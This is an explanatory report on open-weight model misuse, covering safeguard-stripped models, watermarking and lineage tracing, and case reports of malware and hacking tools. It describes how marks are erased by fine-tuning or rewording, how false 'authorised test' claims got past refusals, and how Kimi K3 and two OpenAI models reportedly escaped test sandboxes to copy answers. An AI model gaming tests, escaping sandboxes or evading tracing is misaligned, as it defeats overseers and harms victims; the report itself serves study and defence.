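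The main argument for removing such models is that publishing them helps people who could not have made them. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost Anthropic thousands of dollars, but downloading someone else's version costs nothing and takes no experience. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution without restrictions was a different matter.

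People who make these tools reply that no one can infer a user's intentions from a model's willingness to answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, said removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine", and he calls the safety training Heretic removes censorship. A security tester may need a model that will write an attack on the tester's own system, and researchers who study refusals need models without them for comparison. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker he felt torn about whether platforms should allow such models.

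The reply is convincing for stripped models in general but weak for a model whose uploader advertises it for attacks. Hugging Face's rule depends on what a model is "designed" to do, and the uploader's description is usually the best evidence of that. But an uploader can delete the incriminating words and publish the same weights again. To limit dangerous capabilities, a platform would have to test the models, and the result would also count against the security tester's copy.

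Removal probably works best against casual users, who take the first version they find. Someone prepared to search archives or learn to strip a model is much harder to stop. A platform could also restrict a stripped model to people it had vetted. This would preserve some research uses and leave a record of who had downloaded the model. The uploader of the remaining GLM-5.3 derivative only asks users to tick a box, which would not keep out a fraudster.

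### From downloads to use

Download figures seem to reflect actual use better than counts of models do, but they are hard to interpret. Tech Times UK's *Millions Flock to Uncensored AI as Developers Tear Down Chatbot Safety Guardrails* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B had passed 10 million downloads. The headline equates downloads with people, but one person may try twenty versions, and an automated system may download the same file every time it starts.

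Average download counts can also mislead. The listings in the Monet study averaged 8,801 downloads each, but one model had 19 million, about 9% of the total. CivArchive's listings account for roughly 90% of all recorded downloads, even though all of them are copies from other sites. Its counter may well measure something different from Civitai's, so adding the two could produce a meaningless figure.

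Even specialists have trouble with these figures. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models with more than 3 billion combined downloads, and describes the historical data as prone to large, unexplained variations. It identifies derivatives from a tag that names the parent model, so it misses derivatives without the tag. It also leaves out copies repackaged for personal computers. That is reasonable in a study of which developers' models people build on, but a study of misuse would need those copies, because they are the easiest to run where nobody is monitoring.

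Evidence from software is a little more informative. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on GitHub that included, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored language model. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used image models from their list, but judged only 15 to be designed for harmful services. Most of the others were general tools for making pictures or training models. One of the 15 was a role-play program that combined an uncensored language model with a sexual image model, and its characters included a 17-year-old girl. These details are visible in the project's public code, but the code does not show how many people have run the program or what they asked it to draw.

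A platform could learn more from its own logs than outside researchers can from its public pages. It could check whether 10,000 downloads came from thousands of accounts or from one company's servers, and whether the people downloading a banned model had also uploaded others.

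## Experiments on marking and tracing models

A sharing platform cannot follow a model after someone downloads it, but people may later come across text the model wrote, a service that runs it, or an altered copy of its files. Researchers have developed tests for all three situations. If a bank's customers receive fraudulent emails, a test may show which model wrote them. If a new chatbot answers much as Heron does, a test may show whether it runs on Heron. If an unlabelled model appears on a sharing platform, a test may show which model its maker started from.

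None of these tests can detect use as it happens, because someone first has to find the email, the chatbot or the file and suspect it. The fraudster who runs Heron Free on a disconnected computer leaves nothing to test until a message reaches a victim. Tracing is therefore mainly useful for investigating harm afterwards and for studying how models spread.

### How a watermark in text works

A text watermark is a slight preference for certain words, too weak for a reader to notice but strong enough for a program with the right key to detect. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) explains a scheme published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, on which many others build. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Before each draw, the watermarking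 software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a set of favoured tokens, and raises their scores slightly. After "please pay the", the favoured set might include "invoice" but not "bill", while after other words it might include "bill" but not "invoice". The model can still write an unfavoured word where nothing else fits.

Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured at each point and count how many of them the text contains. The result is a score, z:

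z = (g − yT) / √(T y (1 − y))

T is the number of tokens in the text, y is the share of favoured tokens expected in unmarked text, and g is the number found. The top line is the surplus of favoured tokens over the expected number, and the bottom line is how much the number typically varies by chance. For a text of 200 tokens with y = 0.5, the expected number is 100 and the typical chance variation is √50, or about 7.1. If the text contains 130 favoured tokens, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2.

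Unmarked text scores that high about 11 times in a million, so a bank that scanned a million unmarked emails with this threshold would get about 11 false matches. Most experiments use a looser threshold that allows false positives in 1% of unmarked texts, which would give the bank 10,000 false matches. As with misuse detectors, a few real matches would be hard to find among so many false ones. A 1% false positive rate is more tolerable for an investigator who already has one suspicious email and wants to know where it came from.

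Longer texts also give stronger evidence. If 65% of the tokens are favoured, as in the example, z is 2.1 for a 50-token text message but 8.5 for an 800-token letter. An investigator can strengthen the evidence by pooling several messages from one sender, provided the same model wrote them all.

### Why the mark has to be in the weights

The company behind a closed model can apply this scheme on its own servers, where customers cannot switch it off. Someone who has downloaded Heron controls the software that picks each token, so they can leave out the step that favours some tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the developer of an open-weight model must build the preference into the weights, so that ordinary use produces marked text.

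One way to mark an open-weight model's output is to run the usual scheme on a private copy of the model, train a second copy to imitate the marked output, and release the second copy. But the second copy may learn the pattern imperfectly, while the detector still tests for the original. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called OpenMark, which trains the model and the detector together so that the detector tests for the pattern the model has learned.

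GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of a model's weights, and the developer keeps those numbers as a secret key. To check a text, the developer calculates which changes to the original weights would have made it more likely, and compares them with the key. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) strengthened this mark by training the model further, rewarding it for text that the detector recognised and penalising it for departing from good writing. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of text detected from one small Qwen model rose from 79% to 96%.

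OpenStamp changes only the last layer of the model, which turns internal calculations into a score for each token. The changed layer chooses among a fixed number of lists of favoured tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text, so a reworded sentence tends to lead to the same list. Detection compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The developer must therefore keep the original private, and Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be used on a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Unlike the counting scheme, this comparison has no fixed error rate, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

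A mark can make a model slightly worse. OpenMark reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on four reasoning tests, but by 8.4% in relative terms when the model worked as an agent. The detector recognised 82% of the agent's final answers but did not examine the agent's actions, so it could not have shown that Heron had paid a false invoice. A related method detected 90% of pictures in a short demonstration with an image generator.

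### What ordinary changes do to the mark

Many people use altered copies of open-weight models, often without intending to hide anything. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore tested whether marks survive the most common changes. They marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, altered each marked model, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with it. The table shows their result for the copy trained to imitate marked output and the results of three later methods.

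| Method | False positives allowed | Detected before changes | After compression | After merging | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of marked output | 5% | 99% | 98–99% | 50% | 35% after 500 steps; 22% after 2,500 |
| MarkTune | 1% | 96% | 75% | 58% | Full fine-tuning not tested |
| OpenMark | 1% | 92% | 77–91% | 28% | 43% after 300 steps; 17% after 1,500 |
| OpenStamp | 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Not reported | 100% on news text; 70% on answers to instructions |

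The rows cannot be used to rank the methods, because the models, training data and false-positive rates differ. The 22% in the first row is a weak result, since a detector that guessed at random would catch 5% of marked texts at the same false-positive rate.

Compression did the least damage overall, as expected of a technique designed to change a model's behaviour as little as possible. MarkTune still lost about a fifth of its detections.

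Merging weakened the mark more. The 50% and 28% figures come from equal blends of the marked model with its unmarked original. Gloaguen and colleagues note that this is a harsher test than usual, because people who adapt models normally merge ones that all descend from the marked release. If every model in the merge carries the mark, more of it may remain.

Fine-tuning is the most serious problem because it is a common way to adapt a model. Ordinary text contains both favoured and unfavoured words, so further training on it teaches the model to use the unfavoured ones again. When Xue and colleagues tested this explanation, the mark largely survived fine-tuning on marked text but collapsed after fine-tuning on ordinary text. They then trained OpenMark to resist such changes. It held up better than the older methods, but after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning it caught only about one text in six.

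How much the mark fades depends on the fine-tuning task. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model on mathematics, they still detected 55% of its general writing after 2,500 steps, but the mark faded more on mathematical text. OpenStamp shows the same effect. After its marked model was trained to follow instructions, the model's news-style writing was still fully detectable, but detection of its answers to instructions fell to 70%. People mostly give models instructions and questions, so the 70% figure is the better guide to detection in practice.

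Longer training may help the mark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on about 9 billion tokens of marked output instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they detected 63% of its output, compared with 47% for the briefly trained version. They doubt this would be affordable for large models, and the improvement may not carry over to such models.

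Someone can also weaken the mark by rewording the text, without changing the model. Light rewording by another program cut MarkTune's detection rate from 96% to 85%, and heavy rewording cut it to 25%. After one rewrite by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, OpenMark's detection rate fell from 92% to 32%. A novelist who has a second model polish a chapter might weaken the mark by accident. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that people can remove, forge or degrade marks and labels in general by fairly simple means.

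### Which model is behind a service

A developer who suspects that a chatbot runs on its model can send the chatbot questions, which is much more useful than having only a few stray texts to examine. One approach is to plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. The developer can later type the phrase into the suspected service to see whether it gives that reply. This cannot help with a model released without a fingerprint.

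Comparing models' ordinary answers is an unreliable way to trace their origins, because models trained on similar data can resemble one another more closely than a model resembles its own derivative. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did.

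Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a more dependable clue in the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, and a model predicts those it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. A developer can take a sample of these examples, measure how well the suspected service predicts each one, and check whether it predicts the later ones better. An unrelated model may have trained on the same texts, but how well it predicts them should not depend on the developer's random order.

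The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match, so detecting it takes many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is about the size of chance variation with 10,000 examples, but ten times that size with a million. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and allowing for this by comparing the answers with those of an unrelated model cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about ten.

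Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose training data is public. In all but six cases, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the two models were unrelated) was at most about one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had damaged them in the course of obscuring their origin. The test also works when a service returns only text, without probabilities. It also suggested that a Pythia model researchers often use was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation.

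The test works without a planted mark, but it requires the order of the training data, which most developers keep private. A developer can run it internally, but a court or regulator would have to trust the developer's result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can repeat the test. The test may also take many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used about 5 million tokens for each OLMo derivative.

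They also tried to identify a model from its text alone, without a watermark. The method that needs less computation looks for short sequences of words that appear in both the text and the training data, and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.3, which is no evidence. It fell to 0.002 with 6.4 million tokens, roughly the length of fifty novels. The method could help estimate how much of a social network's text comes from a given model, but it could not show who wrote a particular post.

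The other method repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model unusually well. It needs far less text. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the typical p-value was 0.0014, although in a quarter of trials it was above 0.06. The test was cheap because OLMo's developers had already published three versions of the model trained on differently shuffled data, but most developers would have to pay for the retraining. In experiments with very small models, the method also stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on.

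### Which model a file came from

A model file gives an investigator much stronger evidence than text does, because it contains all the weights. Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, so two developers who train separately start from different weights. Someone who fine-tunes Heron starts from Heron's finished weights instead. Zhu and colleagues base their test on this difference. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to reject, is that the two models began from independent random starting points.

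Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. Their numbering is arbitrary because the random starting point of training determines which unit does which job. There is therefore no particular reason for unit 17 in Heron to resemble unit 17 in a model trained separately from scratch, even on the same data, but unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy of Heron will still look much like the original. The test matches every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how well the unit numbers agree. All orderings are equally likely for independent models, so the researchers can calculate an exact p-value for each layer and combine the results.

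The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values for related pairs were below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, too small for the computer to store as ordinary numbers. The maker of one of the models had copied Llama 2 and trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Llama 2. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no relation.

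A lineage test therefore still works after fine-tuning that would leave a text watermark barely detectable. But someone can disguise a model by rearranging its internal parts without changing its answers, and the exact test then fails. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that compares two sets of weights within each layer, which anyone rearranging the model would probably have to move together. This test also works on models of different designs. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make a smaller model, and it still recognised a derivative after the researchers had retrained any one of 32 layer components from scratch. It has no guaranteed error rate, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked much like genuine p-values.

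### Two trillion pairs

Comparing two models takes little computation, but a platform with 2 million models has about 2 trillion pairs to compare. At an illustrative one second per pair, a single computer would need about 63,000 years to compare them all. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models, which make about 4.5 trillion pairs.

A platform could instead compare each model with 100 known base models. For two million models, that would take 200 million comparisons, which 100 computers could finish in about 23 days at the same speed. If 5,000 new models arrived every day, the platform would need to make 500,000 more comparisons a day.

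So many comparisons also produce false matches. With a 1% false-positive rate, 200 million comparisons of unrelated models would give 2 million. But the platform can use a far stricter threshold because p-values for undisguised relatives are so small. With a threshold of one in a trillion, it would expect no false matches and would still have found all 69 related pairs in the Llama experiment. It could tighten the threshold much less for text watermarks, because a stricter threshold also misses more marked texts.

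Comparing an unlabelled file with base models can show that it comes from Heron, but not whether its maker started from Heron itself or from Heron Free. It also misses models whose base is not on the list. Horwitz and colleagues (2025) have reconstructed family trees from weights alone, but Casper and colleagues judge that doing this for a whole platform is not feasible with current methods and equipment. A platform looking for altered copies of one banned model has an easier task, since it needs only one comparison per file.

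### What a match proves

Suppose a detector for Heron matches 92% of Heron's texts and 1% of other texts, about the rates OpenMark achieved. A match is then 92 times more likely if Heron wrote the text than if it didn't. If the text was otherwise equally likely to have come from any of 1,000 sources, the odds are still about 11 to 1 against Heron having written it. If other evidence has narrowed the sources to five equally likely models, the odds are 23 to 1 that Heron wrote it. Xue and colleagues also checked whether their detectors confuse one marked model with another. Each detector flagged at least 90.9% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the texts from two other marked models.

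The absence of a match is much harder to interpret, because an investigator usually does not know whether the suspect's copy of Heron would be unaltered or fine-tuned. It is strong evidence against an unaltered copy, which would escape detection only 8% of the time. It is very weak evidence against a copy fine-tuned for 1,500 steps, which would escape 83% of the time.

Even when a match is certain, it identifies only the model. Every copy of Heron has the same mark, so a marked email could have come from the home user, the freight firm or a customer of the hosting company. Tse and colleagues list the inability to trace misuse to its source among the risks of open release, and a shared mark does not solve this problem. The mark also does not show intent, because anyone with a copy can produce marked text and plant it to incriminate someone else.

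Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key set off detectors for other keys no more often than unmarked text would. In a staged release, a developer could therefore give each vetted partner a copy with its own key and use the marked text to find out whose copy had leaked. This would stop working once the developer published one version for everyone.

A lineage match is extremely strong evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't show whether the first came from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. Investigators have to work that out from upload dates and the developer's own records. The match also doesn't show what the adapter changed. Heron Free and a harmless version of Heron trained on Swahili conversations would both match the original.

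### Merged, distilled and disguised models

A merged model has more than one parent. Casper and colleagues report that methods for inferring a model's ancestry have focused on models with a single parent, and that researchers still lack good ways to measure how much each parent contributed. This gap matters if one parent is harmless and the other has had its safeguards removed.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's output, breaks the link between the two models' weights. The new model can start from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent by definition, however much it learned from the original. A watermark might still reveal the connection. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate a marked one, the new model picked up most of the mark. But the two models had the same design, and the training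 used the marked model's full probabilities for each token, which many services do not provide.

Deliberate concealment is the hardest case, because nobody can list in advance every way of disguising a model. Zhu and colleagues describe the adversary they simulated as only somewhat strong. Casper and colleagues say there are no standard tests of how well marks survive several changes in a row, such as compression followed by fine-tuning, although real derivatives have often been changed more than once.

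Someone who adapts a model honestly could instead use cryptographic methods to prove, in principle, that it went through a particular training process, for example one without a certain kind of harmful data, without revealing the data. For models with billions of parameters, these proofs currently require far too much computation to be practical, and someone with hostile aims would not supply one anyway.

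Few developers seem to use even the existing methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other means of tracing the model as a safety measure. Some developers may have marked their models without disclosing it. If so, only they can run the detector, and a bank that received a suspicious email would not know which developer to ask.

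## Case reports of misuse and misbehaviour

In the clearest published cases, investigators found the open-weight model's name in a piece of malware or in a server's request log. They have rarely needed a watermark or a lineage test to identify the model. In other cases, they could tell that someone had used AI but never learned which model.

| Case | Who noticed | From what trace | How they identified the model | Who could act |
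|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials, 2025 | Ukraine's computer emergency team | Emails and malware samples | Its name was in the code | Hugging Face; the targets |
| Hacking tool run on a stranger's server, June 2026 | A security company | Requests to the server | The tool asked for models by name | The server's owner |
| Break-in by an AI agent, May 2026 | The same company | The agent's actions | The model ran out of view | The owner of the network |
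| Images of child sexual abuse, 2026 | Analysts and the public | The images | Visible mistakes suggest AI, but not a particular model | Websites; police |
| Kimi K3 copying test answers, August 2026 | The testers | Commands and downloaded files | The testers had chosen it | The testers; anyone else running the model |

### Malware with the model's name inside

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware it called LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. The attackers emailed it to government bodies in a ZIP archive, and one version had the file name of an "uncensored" AI image generator, according to The Hacker News (2025). Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a sample that generated images from users' prompts to disguise its malicious activity. CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian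 military intelligence.

The malware contained written descriptions of tasks, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight programming model, through Hugging Face's online service. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, the model returned one-line Windows commands. The malware ran them to collect documents and information about the computer, then sent the results to the attackers' servers.

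Analysts could read the model's name and the service's address in the malware's code. Although the model had open weights, the attackers used it through a company's servers, much as they would have used a closed model. Hugging Face could cancel the accounts involved, and without answers from the model the malware would have had no commands to run.

Hugging Face would have had more trouble being the first to notice the attack. A system administrator might ask for a command that lists a computer's hardware, so a detector that checked requests one at a time would probably have let this one pass. But the descriptions were fixed, so every infected computer sent the same text. Once CERT-UA had published its findings, a host that kept records could search them for that text.

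The attackers could have avoided this by running Qwen on their own server. Analysts with a sample of the malware would still have found the descriptions, and perhaps the model's name, but no company could have cut off access. If the attackers had generated the commands beforehand and written them into the program, the sample might have contained no evidence that they used AI.

### A hacking tool on a borrowed server

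On 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to an Ollama server exposed to the internet. The security company Sysdig recorded the tool's requests for about eight and a half hours, according to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026). The tool returned two days later. Sysdig named it VAPT, short for vulnerability assessment and penetration testing.

VAPT breaks an attack into stages and sends the model a separate instruction for each. The model is told to identify the software running on a target, match that software with known flaws, suggest an attack that exploits a flaw, and find any passwords in the files the attack yields. Ordinary software carries out the model's suggestions and returns the results. In one version, a separate program, rather than the model, determines whether an attack worked.

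Every request included the full instructions for its stage, so Sysdig could reconstruct most of the tool's design and follow its development. During the first session, the tool's author added some stages and rewrote others, producing three versions of the stage that examines websites. The tool ran the password stage well over a hundred times across the sessions.

The requests also named at least seven models. Four were open-weight, including a Llama model with its refusals removed. The other three were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama cannot run. Clark concludes that the tool could work with many services and that its operator had switched it from paid ones to a free server. The names are weak evidence of which model did the work, because a request log records only which model the tool requested, and a server's owner can give any model any name.

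This may not have been an attack, although the article refers to a "threat actor". All the targets were on private networks. They included two invented practice applications and a range of addresses used by HackTheBox, a training service for security testers. Clark concedes that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, but points out that using someone else's server without permission is illegal anyway.

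The instructions repeatedly told the model that it was helping with an authorised test. Clark treats this as a way to keep the model cooperative, and the same kind of claim often got past GLM-5.3's refusals in Anthropic's tests. But the claim may have been true for practice targets. VAPT is good evidence that people can develop hacking tools on exposed servers at no cost, but not that anyone has used this tool against a victim.

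The server's owner could have stopped the activity by closing the server to the internet or adding a login. But an owner who leaves a server open is probably not reading its logs either. Clark expects such owners to notice heavy processor use and an open port, but not a series of hacking instructions. The internet providers could presumably have matched the tool's addresses, all on Indian residential connections, to a subscriber.

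Criminals also sell access to servers like this one, which makes the users harder to trace. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. It describes a business that finds exposed systems, checks that they work and sells access to them. If a buyer's requests pass through the seller's machines, the server's log will contain the seller's address, not the buyer's.

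### A break-in with the model out of sight

Sysdig had documented a different attack in May 2026, in which an AI agent exploited one known flaw and then moved between systems four times to reach an internal database. Sysdig could observe the agent's actions, but the model behind it ran elsewhere.

That model could have been closed, open-weight and rented from a host, or running on the attacker's own computer. A command sent to a database looks the same in all three cases. Victims probably couldn't tell that an attack used a self-hosted model, so investigators may already have recorded some of these attacks as the work of an unknown model.

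It can be uncertain whether an attack even involved AI. VAPT makes a target computer print one odd word before a command's result and another after it, so that software can find the result. Sysdig has seen other agent-driven attacks do the same with different words. Clark considers these markers a strong sign of automated, agent-driven tools, because a person reading a screen doesn't need them. But programmers also put markers in ordinary scripts, so the markers are better evidence of automation than of AI. Defenders can still search their logs for VAPT's particular words until its author changes them.

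To confirm that an attacker used a self-hosted model, investigators usually need evidence from the attacker's side. Police may seize the computer, or the attacker may leave its files exposed. An attacker who also uses a closed service may describe the rest of the operation to that service. OpenAI learned this way that people in the campaign against Japan's prime minister were running models on their own machines.

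### Abuse images and the models behind them

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. It identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to about 1,050. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, and some images were of children under two.

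Videos increased even faster the year before. IWF analysts found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme legal category.

These are counts of what analysts found, so they can rise because people made more images or analysts found a larger share. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that its video total depends on where analysts search and what the public reports. Still, better searching alone is unlikely to explain an increase from 13 to 3,443. The same page notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. That is a plausible cause, but the two trends do not show how many of the videos came from open models.

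To judge whether AI made an image, analysts look for obvious mistakes and consider what victims say about it, according to Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026). A hand with six fingers suggests that AI made the image but doesn't identify the model, because many models have drawn such hands. The method also becomes less useful as models improve. If an analyst mistakes an AI image for a photograph, the charity's count of AI images will be too low, and police may search for a child who does not exist.

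The case for blaming open models therefore depends on other evidence, such as the research cited by Casper and colleagues and the image add-ons that Wang and colleagues found on sharing platforms. The case is strongest for images of a particular child, because an offender who holds the weights can train a model on photographs of that child. Some popular image programs also save the prompt and the model's name in each image file. Police who seize a computer may find this data, along with the model itself. Many websites remove this data from uploaded pictures, so analysts who find an image online may never see it.

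A website can take an image down without knowing which model made it. Sites commonly compare uploads with a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but they can't match a newly generated image until someone has found it and added its fingerprint.

### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

In August 2026, Paul Kassianik and Yaron Singer of Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported on a test of Kimi K3's cybersecurity skills. Newspapers described the incident as the model's escape, but it did not attack anyone. Kassianik and Singer had built the test environment with Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute.

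Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a security puzzle inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, quotes the researchers' account. The model examined its network connection and found that most websites were blocked but not GitHub, which was permitted for installing and updating software. It downloaded the benchmark's official files, which included the solutions, and read the answer.

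The researchers call this specification gaming, which is close in meaning to reward hacking. They blame both the sandbox and the model. Singer said that Kimi's use of the loophole suggested it lacked the internal guardrails of other models (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). The UK AI Security Institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Moonshot declined to comment when 每日经济新闻 asked about the case (*Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？*, 2026).

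The institute has a good point about the sandbox. Downloading files from a permitted public website is also much weaker evidence of misbehaviour than breaking an explicit rule, as GLM-5.3 did when Irregular told it not to write out code from memory. Kimi K3 did do something its testers had not intended, and a company would want to know that before giving the model access to its network. Singer told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails made it "a very good hacking model" (quoted in The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox*, 2026), but the incident is little evidence of how well it can hack, because copying an answer from GitHub takes no hacking skill.

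Frontier could easily identify the model because it had chosen Kimi K3 and controlled the machine. It could also close the gap for its next test. The researchers advise others to block all network access by default and to read the commands a model runs as well as its score. A tester who looked only at the score would have recorded a success. Other models may have taken the same shortcut in tests where nobody checked.

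An attack in July 2026 shows how much easier it is to identify the models responsible when a central operator runs them. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they used stolen passwords or keys, along with further security flaws, to enter part of Hugging Face's live systems. The following week, OpenAI announced which models were responsible. If someone's private copy of Kimi K3 had carried out the same attack, Moonshot would have had no record of the test, and Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own computers.

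### Why closed models fill the reports

Companies that run closed models publish many of the reports about AI misuse, because they have access to users' accounts and conversations. An attacker who uses a self-hosted model is much less likely to appear in such a report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to which models attackers prefer.

A shortage of reports about attackers using self-hosted models fits both widespread hidden use and very little use. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 attackers use closed models and another 100 use self-hosted ones. If investigators identify and publish 20 cases from the first group and one from the second, about 95% of the reports will concern closed models, even though the groups are equally large. The same 21 reports would appear if only five attackers used self-hosted models and investigators identified and published a fifth of the cases in each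 group.

Self-hosting might really be less common, because the best closed models are still somewhat better and don't require users to have expensive hardware. Some attackers may also find a host or an exposed server private enough.

The main American companies have different kinds of evidence about attackers and open models. Google employs teams that investigate malware and break-ins, so it could study PROMPTSTEAL even though the attackers had used Alibaba's model. OpenAI's evidence about the campaign against Japan's prime minister came from one of its own users. Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 measured what an attacker could do with the model, which helps predict a move to open models but doesn't show that one has happened. None of this evidence can establish what share of attackers have moved to open models.

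The companies also decide which cases to publish. Reporting a banned account shows customers and governments that a company is vigilant, and a report about an open model may hurt a competitor. That makes it worth looking for confirmation elsewhere, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the cases.

Arguments about what models can do cannot fill the gap either, because showing that nobody can prevent a kind of attack does not show how often it happens. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that a free model such as Kimi K3 cannot have guardrails and that nothing can stop someone from using it for attacks. The first claim is too strong, since open-weight models do refuse requests until someone gets around or removes their safeguards. The second is close to the truth for a copy that someone runs privately.

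A fairer estimate would start from harm rather than a company's logs. For example, researchers could search all the malware found in a year for samples that call a language model, and count how many refer to each model. This would include attackers whom no AI company had noticed, but it would miss those who used a model to write their malware and left no reference to the model in the code.

### Looking for the harm instead of the model

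A victim can notice an attack regardless of which model the attacker used or where it ran. If the fraudster running Heron Free persuades the freight firm to pay a false invoice, the firm's bank may notice that the money is going to a new account, even if it doesn't know that a model wrote the email.

Most of the methods for finding harm in this way are older than language models:

| Where investigators look | What they may find | Main weakness |
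|---|---|---|
| The victim's network | Stolen passwords in use, odd commands, connections to an AI service | Rarely identifies a private model |
| Malware samples | Prompts, model names, access keys | Nothing, if the attacker used AI only beforehand |
| Images in circulation | Known fingerprints, visible mistakes | New images have no known fingerprint, and mistakes are becoming rarer |
| Seized devices | Model files, prompts, finished images | Police need a suspect first |
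| Orders for physical materials | Suspicious combinations of goods or buyers | Only for harms that require a purchase |

The first four usually work only after harm has begun, and sometimes after it is complete. An office that finds PROMPTSTEAL on one computer can still disconnect the others, and CERT-UA's warning let other organisations search for the same files. But when an offender has used a child's photographs, taking down one image does not undo the harm to the child, because copies may already be elsewhere.

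Checks on purchases can catch misuse earlier. Someone who asks a privately run model how to make a dangerous virus leaves no record with a host, but may then have to order DNA from a company that synthesises it. Many of these companies compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. The checks work equally well against someone who learned the method from a textbook. They fail if the person finds a supplier that doesn't check, or designs a sequence the check doesn't recognise.

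Detection at the point of harm is much weaker for harms that need only a computer. A fraudster has nothing to buy, and a person who makes abuse images and never shares them may leave nothing for outsiders to find. Such detection can protect people, but it is a poor way to study how open-weight models are misused, because a bank that blocks a fraudulent payment has no reason to find out what software wrote the email behind it.

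### What incident databases record

Public incident databases depend mostly on news stories and other published reports, so they share their sources' biases. AI Incident Database's *APT28* includes an unusually full entry for LAMEHUG, based on two reports, with the model, the host and the degree of confidence that APT28 was responsible. It could include those details because CERT-UA had found the model's name in the code and published it.

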